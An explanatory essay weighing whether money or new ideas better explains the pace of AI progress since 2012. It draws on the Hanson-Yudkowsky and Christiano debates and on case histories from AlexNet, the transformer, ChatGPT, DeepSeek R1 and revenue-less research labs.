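# Does Commercial Reinvestment or Conceptual Insight Better Explain the Pace of AI Progress?

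## The two explanations and what would tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved very quickly since about 2012. That year a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, beat older methods at recognising photographs by a wide margin. Within a decade, neural networks could write essays and working computer code. People who study the field disagree about what sets this pace. Some say it is money, because useful systems bring in customers and investors, who pay for the computers and staff behind the next systems. Others say it is ideas, because progress waits until somebody understands something new, and money is then spent exploiting that discovery. Both clearly play some part, but forecasts of AI and proposals to slow it down depend a good deal on which of them governs the speed.

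### Two causal chains

According to the commercial reinvestment account, money earned from commercial use, or invested in expectation of it, mainly sets the pace of AI progress. A capable system attracts customers or investors, whose money buys chips, electricity and researchers' work. These yield a more capable system, which attracts more money. Any step in this cycle can fail. A regulator may forbid the system's use, chip factories may have no more chips to sell, or a computer ten times larger may make a barely better product.

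According to the conceptual insight explanation, the pace of AI progress depends mainly on the arrival of new ideas, which money cannot reliably produce. Someone discovers something new about how machines can learn and turns it into a method, which reaches a capability that older methods could not reach at any affordable price. Spending follows. The new capability may bring in money to hire more researchers, but nothing guarantees that they will have the next idea, so the process does not sustain itself.

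*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky exchanged in late 2008, discusses both mechanisms. Yudkowsky called a process whose output becomes its own input a "cycle", and his everyday example was the reinvestment of profits. He used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. One insight often leads to another, but insights do not cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's steps and get a calculus twice as powerful.

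A tiny difference can decide whether a cycle fades or grows. Yudkowsky's illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The team brought k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, to 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky's other example was a program that makes code run faster, which its programmers then apply to its own code. If the first pass gains 20 percent, the second brings the total to 24 percent and the third to 24.8. The total never passes 25 percent because each pass adds only a fifth of what the previous pass added.

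The same calculation works for money. Suppose each dollar of AI spending brings in k dollars for the next round. If k is 0.8, an initial $1 billion leads to total spending of $1 billion/(1 − 0.8) = $5 billion, and then the process stops. If k is above 1, spending grows until chips, power or customers run short. Commercial reinvestment can therefore sustain growth only if k is above 1 or outside funders keep making up the shortfall.

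### Why "compute or algorithms" is a different question

Most of the numbers in this debate concern computation, or "compute". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. Training compute is the total used to train one model. Experimental compute is what a company uses to test research ideas, rather than to train the models it releases or answer customers' requests. Both need the same chips, so training one very large model for release can leave a company with too little compute for research.

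Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It rises with better algorithms, better data and better training methods. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

Suppose that a company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP in the reference year. Two years later it uses 10^25 FLOP, and its methods have improved so far that any given result takes a quarter of the computation it used to. Effective compute has grown 10 × 4 = 40 times. Because the factors multiply, analysts usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where factors add. On that scale compute gets about 62 percent of the credit and efficiency about 38 percent. (The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion at every size of model, which may not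 be true.)

The 62 percent cannot simply be credited to money and the 38 percent to insight, because either could have produced each gain. The fourfold gain in efficiency could have come from one researcher's idea, or from 300 engineers whom the company paid to run thousands of trials on expensive chips and keep the few changes that helped. The tenfold growth in training compute may be due entirely to a larger budget. But the budget may have grown because somebody invented a network design that could make good use of a larger computer, as people often say of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

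The usual measurements make this harder to see, because they define software progress as whatever compute doesn't explain. In a September 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic, Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on takeoff, counted every source of improvement other than compute as software progress, including training algorithms, data quality, prompting strategies and tools built around the model. He guessed that software in this sense had driven about half of the progress of the preceding five years. But a company can get better data by paying experts to write it, and the statistics then count that purchase as an algorithmic gain.

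Money can therefore lead indirectly to an idea. A company might pay a researcher for five years and supply the compute for experiments before the researcher makes a discovery. Economists have studied this for decades as endogenous growth, the theory that an economy's own choices, such as spending on research, produce its new technology. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that economists mostly treat discoveries as coming from outside their models, but he withdrew the remark after Hanson and another commenter pointed to the literature on endogenous growth.

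Nearly all scientists are paid for their work, so if every idea from a paid scientist is credited to money, the commercial account becomes true by definition and no evidence could favour insight. A more useful test is whether another competent group, spending a similar sum, would have produced the same idea at about the same time. A method looks like something money can buy if several funded teams arrive at it within months of each other, but not if a dozen funded teams search for years before one person sees what they all missed.

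### Three kinds of money

"Money drives AI" can mean at least three things, and they imply different futures.

In the narrowest version, developers reinvest the revenue from current AI systems in building the next ones. Progress then depends on how useful current systems are to people who can pay and on whether anyone may legally use them, and it should slow when customers leave. Yudkowsky has pressed the legal point, arguing that cleverness alone doesn't get improvements adopted in large parts of rich economies, such as housing and medicine. He concludes that a system could become very capable without earning much. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that factories, solar panels, semiconductors and data centres leave plenty of room for AI to earn revenue.

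A second source is investors who expect future revenue. They may fund a product that loses money for years, so funding depends on their beliefs, which can become too optimistic about the product's usefulness or collapse without any technical failure. In an online conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano said he expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky asked whether people would spend it in hope of future profit or because the profits had already come. Christiano replied that it would be largely in hope, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too.

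An owner's other businesses can also subsidise research. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and could fund its work from advertising. Subsidised research can continue for a long time without customers of its own, so there may be no loop in which better capability brings in revenue that funds more research. The owner may hope for eventual commercial use, want prestige, or want to keep talent from a rival. If subsidy paid for the important early work, money could still be a cause of progress, but the case for reinvestment would be much weaker.

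In *New report*, his 2013 announcement of a technical paper, Yudkowsky used "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to mean what an intelligent system gains by putting more computing power or better algorithms back into its own thinking. The phrase is easy to confuse with commercial reinvestment, but the process it describes need not involve customers or investors.

### What "better explains" can mean

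People who agree on every fact may still disagree about which account better explains the pace of progress, because "better explains" can refer to several questions. One is which input changed most. Another is which input was scarce, meaning that a little more of it would have helped most. A third is what would have happened without a given input.

Fermi's reactor shows that very different explanations of the same event can all be correct. Over the weeks of construction, the quantity of graphite and uranium changed most, growing to fifty-seven layers. By the final afternoon there was enough material, and only the position of one control rod held the reaction back, so Fermi had it drawn out another twelve inches. The theory of the chain reaction also mattered, because without it nobody would have stacked the graphite.

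Training compute may well be the input to AI that has grown most, but that alone doesn't show which input is scarce. Progress is limited by ideas at a company that has more chips than it can use well, and by money or chip-making capacity at one whose researchers have to wait for chips. The scarce input can also differ between companies and change from year to year.

The hardest question to answer, and the most useful for policy, is what would have happened without a particular idea or some of the money. For an idea, the answer depends on how long the field would have waited for someone else to find it. If the inventor had taken another job, a colleague might have published the same method six months later, or it might have taken ten years. For money, the answer depends on how steeply returns fall. Halving a budget usually cuts progress by less than half, because the last dollar achieves less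 than the first.

### Many small innovations or a few deep ones

Whether spending can produce ideas on demand depends partly on how large the ideas are. Hanson calls this lumpiness, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones.

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a different danger, the possibility that a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. They nicknamed this "foom". Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he found was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never outpaced others. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

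Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a key insight, and he doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few large ones, and that a large community of builders and users accumulates the small ones over time. Engelbart ran out of both followers and funds, so the example is weaker than it looks for separating the effect of ideas from that of money. But it is still evidence that a few correct ideas are not enough.

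Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's cycle had k below 1. A computer might give its users a 10 percent advantage on some problems, but the mouse did not itself design better mice. He compared this with Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. Eurisko could rewrite its own rules of thumb, and even its rules for inventing rules. It won a championship in the war game Traveller without ever having played a human. Then its improvements stopped leading to enough further improvements, and Lenat could take it no further. Yudkowsky argued that Eurisko stalled because it had a closed cycle but no insight, so it searched blindly. The small computers of the time could equally be the reason, and one stalled program is not enough evidence to decide between the two explanations.

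Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about insight than their reputations suggest. Hanson accepted that a few insights have very wide scope and give a lasting advantage. He thought that the sizes of insights follow something like a power law, a pattern with many small items and a few huge ones. This leaves the main question open, because power laws differ in steepness. In a Pareto distribution, the simplest kind, an exponent of 1.16 gives the largest 1 percent of innovations about half of the total value, which could fit Yudkowsky's view. An exponent of 3 gives them about 5 percent, which could fit Hanson's.

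AI progress is more predictable when it comes from many small contributions, because their variations average out. If a year's progress is the sum of 10,000 independent innovations, each as variable as its own average size, the total will typically differ from what one expects by about 1 percent. With four such innovations, it will differ by about 50 percent. A manager can therefore predict what spending on the 10,000 will bring, but spending in the hope of getting one of the four is a gamble. Hanson still attributes progress to ideas, but to ideas that companies can get by paying researchers, so his view fits well with the commercial reinvestment account.

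Ten years later Hanson returned to the subject in a blog post, after Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for lumpiness. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself, without human knowledge of the game, and surpassed its predecessors. Hanson answered that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He relied on research about innovation in general, which he read as showing that most of the value comes from small advances, and he granted exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

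Hanson also proposed a test: if AI research were unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. Across most disciplines, citations follow the same curve once one divides each paper's count by the average for its field and year, and Hanson expected machine learning to fit it too. A few days later, he acknowledged a weakness in the test. Citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, and then the curve would look the same whether the top paper was slightly or vastly better than the next. A reader of the post raised another difficulty, which is that small innovations can still produce a sudden result. Many small improvements preceded the first atomic bomb, none of which added to the explosive yield on its own, and when physicists put them together the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons.

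### Whether investment makes progress smooth

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defended a gradualist view of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. His argument, which rests more directly on money, was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and investors have reason to fund it. If it is worth spending X dollars today on a project that could take over the world, it would have been worth spending half as much six months ago on a project that would merely transform the world, because that project would have earned enormous profits in those six months. He therefore forecast that world output will double over some four-year span before it first doubles within one year.

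The argument also implies that a newcomer can leap ahead only where nobody has tried very hard. In a field where many people already spend heavily, they have found the easy gains, and only small, hard ones remain. Christiano applied this to Go in "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky", a conversation later that September which the researcher Ajeya Cotra joined. By his account, Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a standard rating of playing strength. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, stood about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which at that rate is sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano settled on a lead of roughly ten years.

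He did not regard this as an embarrassment, because very few people had worked on Go before and the leap came when a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. Yudkowsky, who read the case the opposite way, said that AlphaGo broke the trend with little new technology. If both are right, the most famous jump in recent AI is better evidence for the sudden arrival of resources than for a deep idea, so a break in a trend does not by itself point to insight.

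Yudkowsky's main reply was that the path from technology to impact is rarely smooth, regardless of who funds it. A machine with 95 percent of the parts of an aeroplane does not fly 95 percent as well. He asked which digital currency had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of human influence. He also doubted that investors look ahead as well as the argument requires. Financial markets have far more participants than AI research, yet shares connected with the Chinese property company Evergrande were falling sharply that week, weeks after he had read about its troubles. The decisive system might also come from an unusual part of a well-funded field, where someone could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million.

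Christiano thought the examples supported his view. The Wright brothers' aircraft had to improve greatly before it affected any economy, and by then aviation was an industry with many competitors. In his terms, "innovations" start small because few people care about them. As money comes in, they become "industries", which move predictably. The atomic bomb was the hardest case for his view, and he placed it at the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI. Even so, the country that built it accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of all such spending. He said his expectations would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

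Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet but had trouble. They considered the income from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program. Smooth exponential growth would support Christiano's view, and a jumpier path would support Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky objected that competition can hold a product's income far below its value to users, and Christiano argued that the jumps would partly reflect arbitrary choices about when to release something. Most of the rest was an exchange of analogies. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to a tennis match in which one player serves the Industrial Revolution and the other returns the atomic bomb.

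If Christiano's argument is correct, it shows that investment makes progress *smooth*, but not that investment makes it *fast*. A thousand well-paid researchers might find ideas at a steady rate that depends mostly on how hard the subject is, and doubling their number might add very little. Smooth progress could therefore still be limited by ideas, and the jump in Go could still have been caused by money, so telling the two explanations apart requires evidence beyond the shape of the curve.

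### What each account leads one to expect

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down its assumed returns on investment precisely enough that historical evidence could refute them. The table below applies this idea more loosely to money and insight in AI.

| Kind of evidence | If commercial reinvestment sets the pace | If conceptual insight sets the pace |
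|---|---|---|
| Histories of particular advances | Several funded teams reach the same method at about the same time, soon after the hardware allows it | Rich teams stall for years until one group, perhaps a poor one, sees the answer |
| Spending records | Spending rises before capability does, and cuts slow progress | Spending rises after a breakthrough, and extra money brings little until the next one |
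| Shares of compute and software | Software gains track budgets for staff and experimental compute | Software gains arrive irregularly, whatever the budgets |
| Experiments that remove innovations one at a time | The efficiency gain is spread over many small changes | A few changes account for most of the gain |
| Research effort per gain | Each gain may cost more than the last, but the cost is predictable | Cost varies wildly, with long droughts and sudden bargains |
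| Assessments inside AI companies | Researchers mostly lack chips and colleagues | Researchers have chips to spare and lack promising ideas |

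## Case histories of the main advances since 2012

A few well-known advances took AI from sorting photographs in 2012 to writing and testing software in 2026. For each, one can ask how old the idea was, what the work cost, who paid for it and what they hoped to gain, and whether anyone else was close to the same result.

### AlexNet

AlexNet was the network behind the 2012 result in photograph recognition. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, built it with Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Each filter is a grid of adjustable numbers that responds to one pattern, such as a vertical edge, wherever it appears, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect that pattern separately in each part of the image. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects.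 During training, the program compares the network's answer with the correct label and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Almost all of the ideas in AlexNet were old. Yann LeCun built convolutional networks that read handwritten digits at Bell Labs in 1989. According to *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), AlexNet has the same architecture as LeCun's later network LeNet-5 but is much bigger. *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) lists the additions. One is a rule that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, which keeps the training signal from fading in a deep network. Other researchers had proposed it long before. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't just memorise the examples, was newer and came from Hinton's own group.

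Krizhevsky trained AlexNet for five to six days on two GTX 580 chips, which Nvidia sold to video-game players for about $500 each. Canadian public research funds supported the group, with no product in view. AlexNet's error rate was 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, traces the improvement to powerful graphics chips and large collections of images that people had labelled by hand.

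Neither explanation of AI progress neatly fits AlexNet, the Toronto group's 2012 network. Its main idea was more than twenty years old but had lacked sufficient data and computing power, which suggests that hardware was the scarce input. But gamers had paid for the hardware, so the reinvestment that mattered took place in a neighbouring industry. And by 2012 any large technology company could have afforded the two gaming cards used to train AlexNet. Google trained a network on 16,000 processor cores that same year, with much less effect on the field. The Toronto group's better judgement of what to build mattered more than Google's extra hardware. The large investment came afterwards, when Google bought the three researchers' newly formed company in 2013 for a reported $44 million.

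### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go has too many possible continuations for a computer to examine them all. AlphaGo used one network to propose promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. A search procedure used both to look ahead along only the best lines. The first network learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing against itself.

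AlphaGo combined older methods with the new convolutional networks. Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM had learned from self-play in the 1950s, and Monte Carlo tree search dated from 2006. DeepMind also put more engineers and hardware into Go than anyone had before. The strongest version it described in January 2016 used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips during play alone. Google's advertising income paid for this, and nobody expected to recover the money from Go players. DeepMind and Google hoped for general methods and, no doubt, publicity.

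The money was essential, but it did not come from reinvested AI revenue. As Christiano pointed out, Go was a neglected field, so the case provides little evidence of how fast a crowded field can move.

### The transformer

Before 2017 the leading language networks were recurrent. They read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. The influence of early words tended to fade, and a network couldn't process the 500th word until it had finished the 499th, which left most of a graphics chip idle.

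The transformer handles all the words at once by a method called attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by every other word's key to get a set of matching scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and replaces the word's representation with the weighted average of the values. In the usual notation,

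attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where softmax is the step that turns scores into weights and d is the length of each key. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it".

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in Montreal in 2014 as an addition to recurrent networks. In 2017, eight researchers at Google removed the recurrence and kept the attention, creating the transformer. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, which would have cost roughly $1,000 at cloud prices at the time. Salaries and failed trials cost much more, but the total was still tiny by later standards.

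Google's advertising also paid for the development of the transformer, which had an obvious commercial use. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the design on translation, and Google, which had moved its translation service to neural networks only the year before, could use a better and cheaper translator. Google published the design, and a year later OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with no product, used it for the first of its GPT models. OpenAI, rather than Google, took the lead in exploiting the idea. This fits poorly with a version of the reinvestment account in which each company's profits finance its own advances, but it is less of a problem for one about the industry as a whole.

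### GPT-3, the scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction

A GPT model learns by predicting the next word of a text, or more exactly the next fragment of a word. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported how the pretraining loss, the measure of how badly such a model predicts, changes with the size of the training run. It followed a power law over several orders of magnitude. Roughly,

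loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

so that ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The number is small, but it was steady, and a steady return is what an investor wants to see. GPT-3, in May 2020, was a bet on the curve. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, against 1.5 billion for GPT-2 the year before, and it could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples in its instructions.

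*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 online essay, repeats AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's calculation that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. Outside estimates for GPT-3 start at nearly $5 million, about a hundred times as much. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, hoping for products that didn't yet exist, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 soon after it was ready.

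GPT-3 depended on both money and an idea. The model was mostly a larger version of GPT-2, but the scaling laws were an important insight because they gave funders reason to expect that spending more would work. Without them, a hundredfold larger budget would have looked reckless. The money and the idea were complements, and looking at GPT-3 alone can't settle which of them produced it.

The Chinchilla correction is a cleaner test, because for two years companies had the money to train large models but didn't know the best balance between model size and training text. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training text, so a company with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute,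 they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, after training more than 400 models, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. They then built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments of text. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and took about the same compute to train.

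*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests that the mistake lasted because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Both reasons would make the correction a product of investment, since a richer field would soon find an error that had become costly. The second looks doubtful, because in 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues recovered Chinchilla's rule using models with under a billion parameters, which a well-equipped university could train. Several laboratories could have made the correction in 2020 if they had thought to doubt the earlier result. In the meantime they spent millions on models that were too large for their training data.

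### ChatGPT

A model that only predicts text is awkward to use. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deals with this. People first write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. Finally, a training program adjusts the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

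Christiano, who argued for gradual takeoff in the debate with Yudkowsky, was the lead author of the 2017 paper that made reinforcement learning from human feedback practical for neural networks. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. For the largest model, this extra training took less than 2 percent of the compute used in the original training. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model trained this way, as a free "research preview". By one estimate it had 100 million users within two months, and Microsoft soon committed more money to OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion.

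The reinvestment cycle is easier to see in this case than in any earlier one. The technical step, RLHF, was five years old and cheap, but it brought in an enormous amount of money. The case also shows that the financial effect of an advance need not match the size of the idea behind it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* puts RLHF among the changes that clearly matter but cannot sensibly be expressed as a saving in compute, so a measure of efficiency alone would show very little change in November 2022.

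### Reasoning models and the case of DeepSeek

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers at Google had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems when prompted to work step by step. OpenAI's new contribution was to train the model to work this way. Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI, described the simplest training procedure in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The model attempts a problem, perhaps through thousands of steps, and a grader marks the final solution. The training program then uses that one mark as the signal for every step. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the marking, and it uses a lot of compute for each thing the model learns.

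In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests, and published its training method. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training program adjusts it to favor the kinds of answers that score above the group's average. In a version with no human examples, this training alone raised the share of problems the model solved on a hard American mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek estimated that the training cost $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of the underlying model.

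Many people took R1 as proof that ideas matter more than money. DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Fortune (2026) credited it with building a cutting-edge model with fewer computing resources, despite American limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The Information (2026) reported that until June 2026 DeepSeek had never taken outside money and relied on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It had few customers and inferior chips, but it had nearly caught up with the leader in four months.

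The same facts can support the opposite reading. High-Flyer was a hedge fund with money to spend, and it had bought thousands of advanced chips before the export limits began. The published costs leave out salaries, earlier experiments and failed runs. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that the approach worked, and most of the expense of research lies in trying things that don't. In June 2026 it raised $7.4 billion, a decision that The Information attributes to alarm at Mythos, a new model from Anthropic. By July, according to Fortune, it was looking for still more, partly to buy computing capacity. R1 is good evidence that a laboratory can follow others cheaply and without money from customers, but weak evidence that it can stay at the front on ideas alone, which DeepSeek's management seems to have stopped believing.

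### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a software project's files, changes some of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Researchers at Princeton and Google described a general version of this loop in 2022. The next year, a Princeton group built a benchmark from real bug reports, and the best model fixed about 2 percent of the bugs. By autumn 2025, the leading models were fixing more than 70 percent of the bugs in a cleaned-up selection of those reports.

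The progress of coding agents is hard to attribute to a single idea. The underlying models got better, companies applied the training method behind o1 to programming tasks with automatic tests, and engineers improved the surrounding tools. The companies have not published what this cost. Investors paid for much of it, and programmers' subscriptions paid for a growing share. Those programmers were also best placed to report what went wrong. Coding agents therefore fit the commercial reinvestment account better than any of the earlier advances do. They are also the most recent advance, so the account may have become more accurate over time.

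### How close the others were

The table gives the nearest comparable work for each advance, as a test of whether money could have bought it.

| Advance | Nearest comparable work | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland won contests in reading traffic signs and Chinese characters with similar networks on graphics chips | A year earlier, on smaller images |
| AlphaGo, early 2016 | Facebook's program Darkforest joined a move-predicting network to the same kind of search | Same winter, much weaker play |
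| Transformer, June 2017 | Facebook's translation system also used attention and processed words in parallel | One month earlier, different design |
| Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2020 | Baidu researchers published power laws for older networks; Chinese and Korean companies later built models of GPT-3's size | Two years earlier for the laws, one year later for the models |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | No well-known rival correction | The error stood for 26 months |
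| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had chat assistants that they had not released widely | Same year |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek and another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot, published similar recipes in the same week | Four months later |
| Coding agents, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released one that runs from a programmer's command line | Four months from first to last |

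For most of these advances, another team produced a similar result at about the same time, which favours the view that funded teams converge. But some cases are better evidence than others. Cireşan's group and the Facebook translators worked independently and published before the more famous result, so their work shows that other teams could already reach the idea. The reasoning models of January 2025 are much weaker evidence, because OpenAI had announced four months earlier that the method worked, though it kept the details secret. Researchers also change employers and talk to each other, so a short gap between two releases may only mean that information spread quickly.

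Baidu had shown by 2017 that a model's error falls predictably as its training data grows. It also had plenty of money, and several American companies had more money than OpenAI, but none of them trained a language model as large as GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Few organizations were willing to act on the finding, and it is not clear whether commercial reinvestment or conceptual insight better explains why OpenAI was.

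### Is AI research unusually lumpy?

These histories also bear on the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky over lumpiness. Hanson cared about lumpiness because a team that finds a big enough lump could get far ahead of all the others. No team has done so yet, since none of the eight advances gave its inventors a lead of more than about two years, and Google published the transformer for others to use.

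According to Yudkowsky, Hanson thought that systems like AlphaGo Zero were immature and narrow, and that progress would look different once they became general. Yudkowsky asked what evidence short of the world's end could then change Hanson's mind. This was a fair question, which Hanson tried to answer with the citation test.

Hanson's test has another weakness beyond the one he conceded. In the citation model he quoted, researchers are more likely to cite a paper that already has many citations, so a modest advance can end up with a huge count. The curve that Filippo Radicchi and colleagues fitted across disciplines in 2008 gives the top 1 percent of papers about 12 percent of all citations, which is unequal but far from a handful of papers receiving nearly all of them. Machine learning does have some extreme cases, such as a Microsoft paper on image recognition that *Nature* ranked in 2025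 as the most cited of the century in any field. But the number of machine-learning papers has also grown rapidly, and Hanson's test requires dividing a paper's citations by the field's average. He also suggested looking at the value of patents, which would come closer to measuring what an innovation is worth.

The transformer is the obvious candidate for a single large advance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* treats it as the one really big idea in the core learning method of language models, with an advantage over recurrent networks that grows as models get larger. The essay's rough guess is that everything else in that category since 2018 adds up to less than a tenfold gain. Baidu's 2017 power laws came from recurrent networks, so some defenders of this view are wrong to say that language networks didn't improve predictably with size until the transformer arrived.

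Others argue that the transformer sped up progress without causing a sudden jump. It combined attention with several other inventions, including the shortcut connections that make it possible to train very deep networks. A plot of the best available prediction error by year shows no clear step in 2017. The line may get steeper, by less than a factor of two, but a change in how people measured error could account for part of that. On this view, the transformer mainly made better use of large numbers of chips just when companies had begun to buy them, which gave companies a reason to buy more.

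Both sides may be right, because performance can rise smoothly even when the ideas behind it change abruptly. The first cars were hardly better than horses, so a graph of travel speed would show no jump, even though the car was a new design. A new design often starts out worse than the old one, and it enters the record only after people have improved it in obscurity until it is slightly better. Translation came closer to a true jump. Neural networks started to replace hand-built systems in 2014 and had overtaken them within about two years. The smooth curve is useful for forecasting next year's performance, but it is little help in deciding whether money could have produced the transformer, because it doesn't show where the designs came from.

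### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet, AlphaGo and the GPT models, told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said the field was now going back to research, "just with big computers".

His explanation was based on risk. A company that tells researchers to go and discover something may get nothing, but one that buys more data and compute for a known recipe can be fairly sure of some improvement. So companies all chose scaling, which left "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". In the 1990s, by contrast, people had good ideas but could only demonstrate them on computers too small to convince anybody. He pointed out that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he thought might equal about two modern ones. He thought proving an idea takes some compute,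 but not the largest amount in the world.

Patel raised a good objection. The transformer became standard only because people kept testing it at larger sizes and it kept working, so he asked how a laboratory with fifty ideas would know which was the next transformer if it couldn't afford those tests. Sutskever replied that his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $3 billion, and that its rivals spent much of their larger budgets on serving customers and on product staff. Patel mentioned estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever thought OpenAI had to spread that money over many more projects.

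Sutskever's periods are less distinct than their labels suggest. As Patel noted, frontier systems and the compute for experiments kept growing after AlexNet, during the age of research. The age of scaling included the Chinchilla correction, RLHF on large models and the training of reasoning. Sutskever also had a commercial interest in his account, since SSI makes sense as a business only if scaling the existing recipe is not enough. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025), which is a much weaker claim than the headlines suggested. Still, his periods do capture a change in what companies considered safe to spend money on, whether or not he is right about the future.

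SSI has since followed its founder's sequence. In July 2026, after a rare look at SSI's secret research, NVIDIA announced an investment that would increase SSI's compute tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. By August it had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

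### Laboratories without revenue

SSI is one of many firms that investors call "neolabs", research laboratories that put off deciding on products. The investment firm Radical Ventures counted more than 40 that had raised $40 billion over three years. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese version of a study by another investor, Leonis Capital, lists 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion raised since 2024, an average of nearly $800 million each, and says that most have no revenue.

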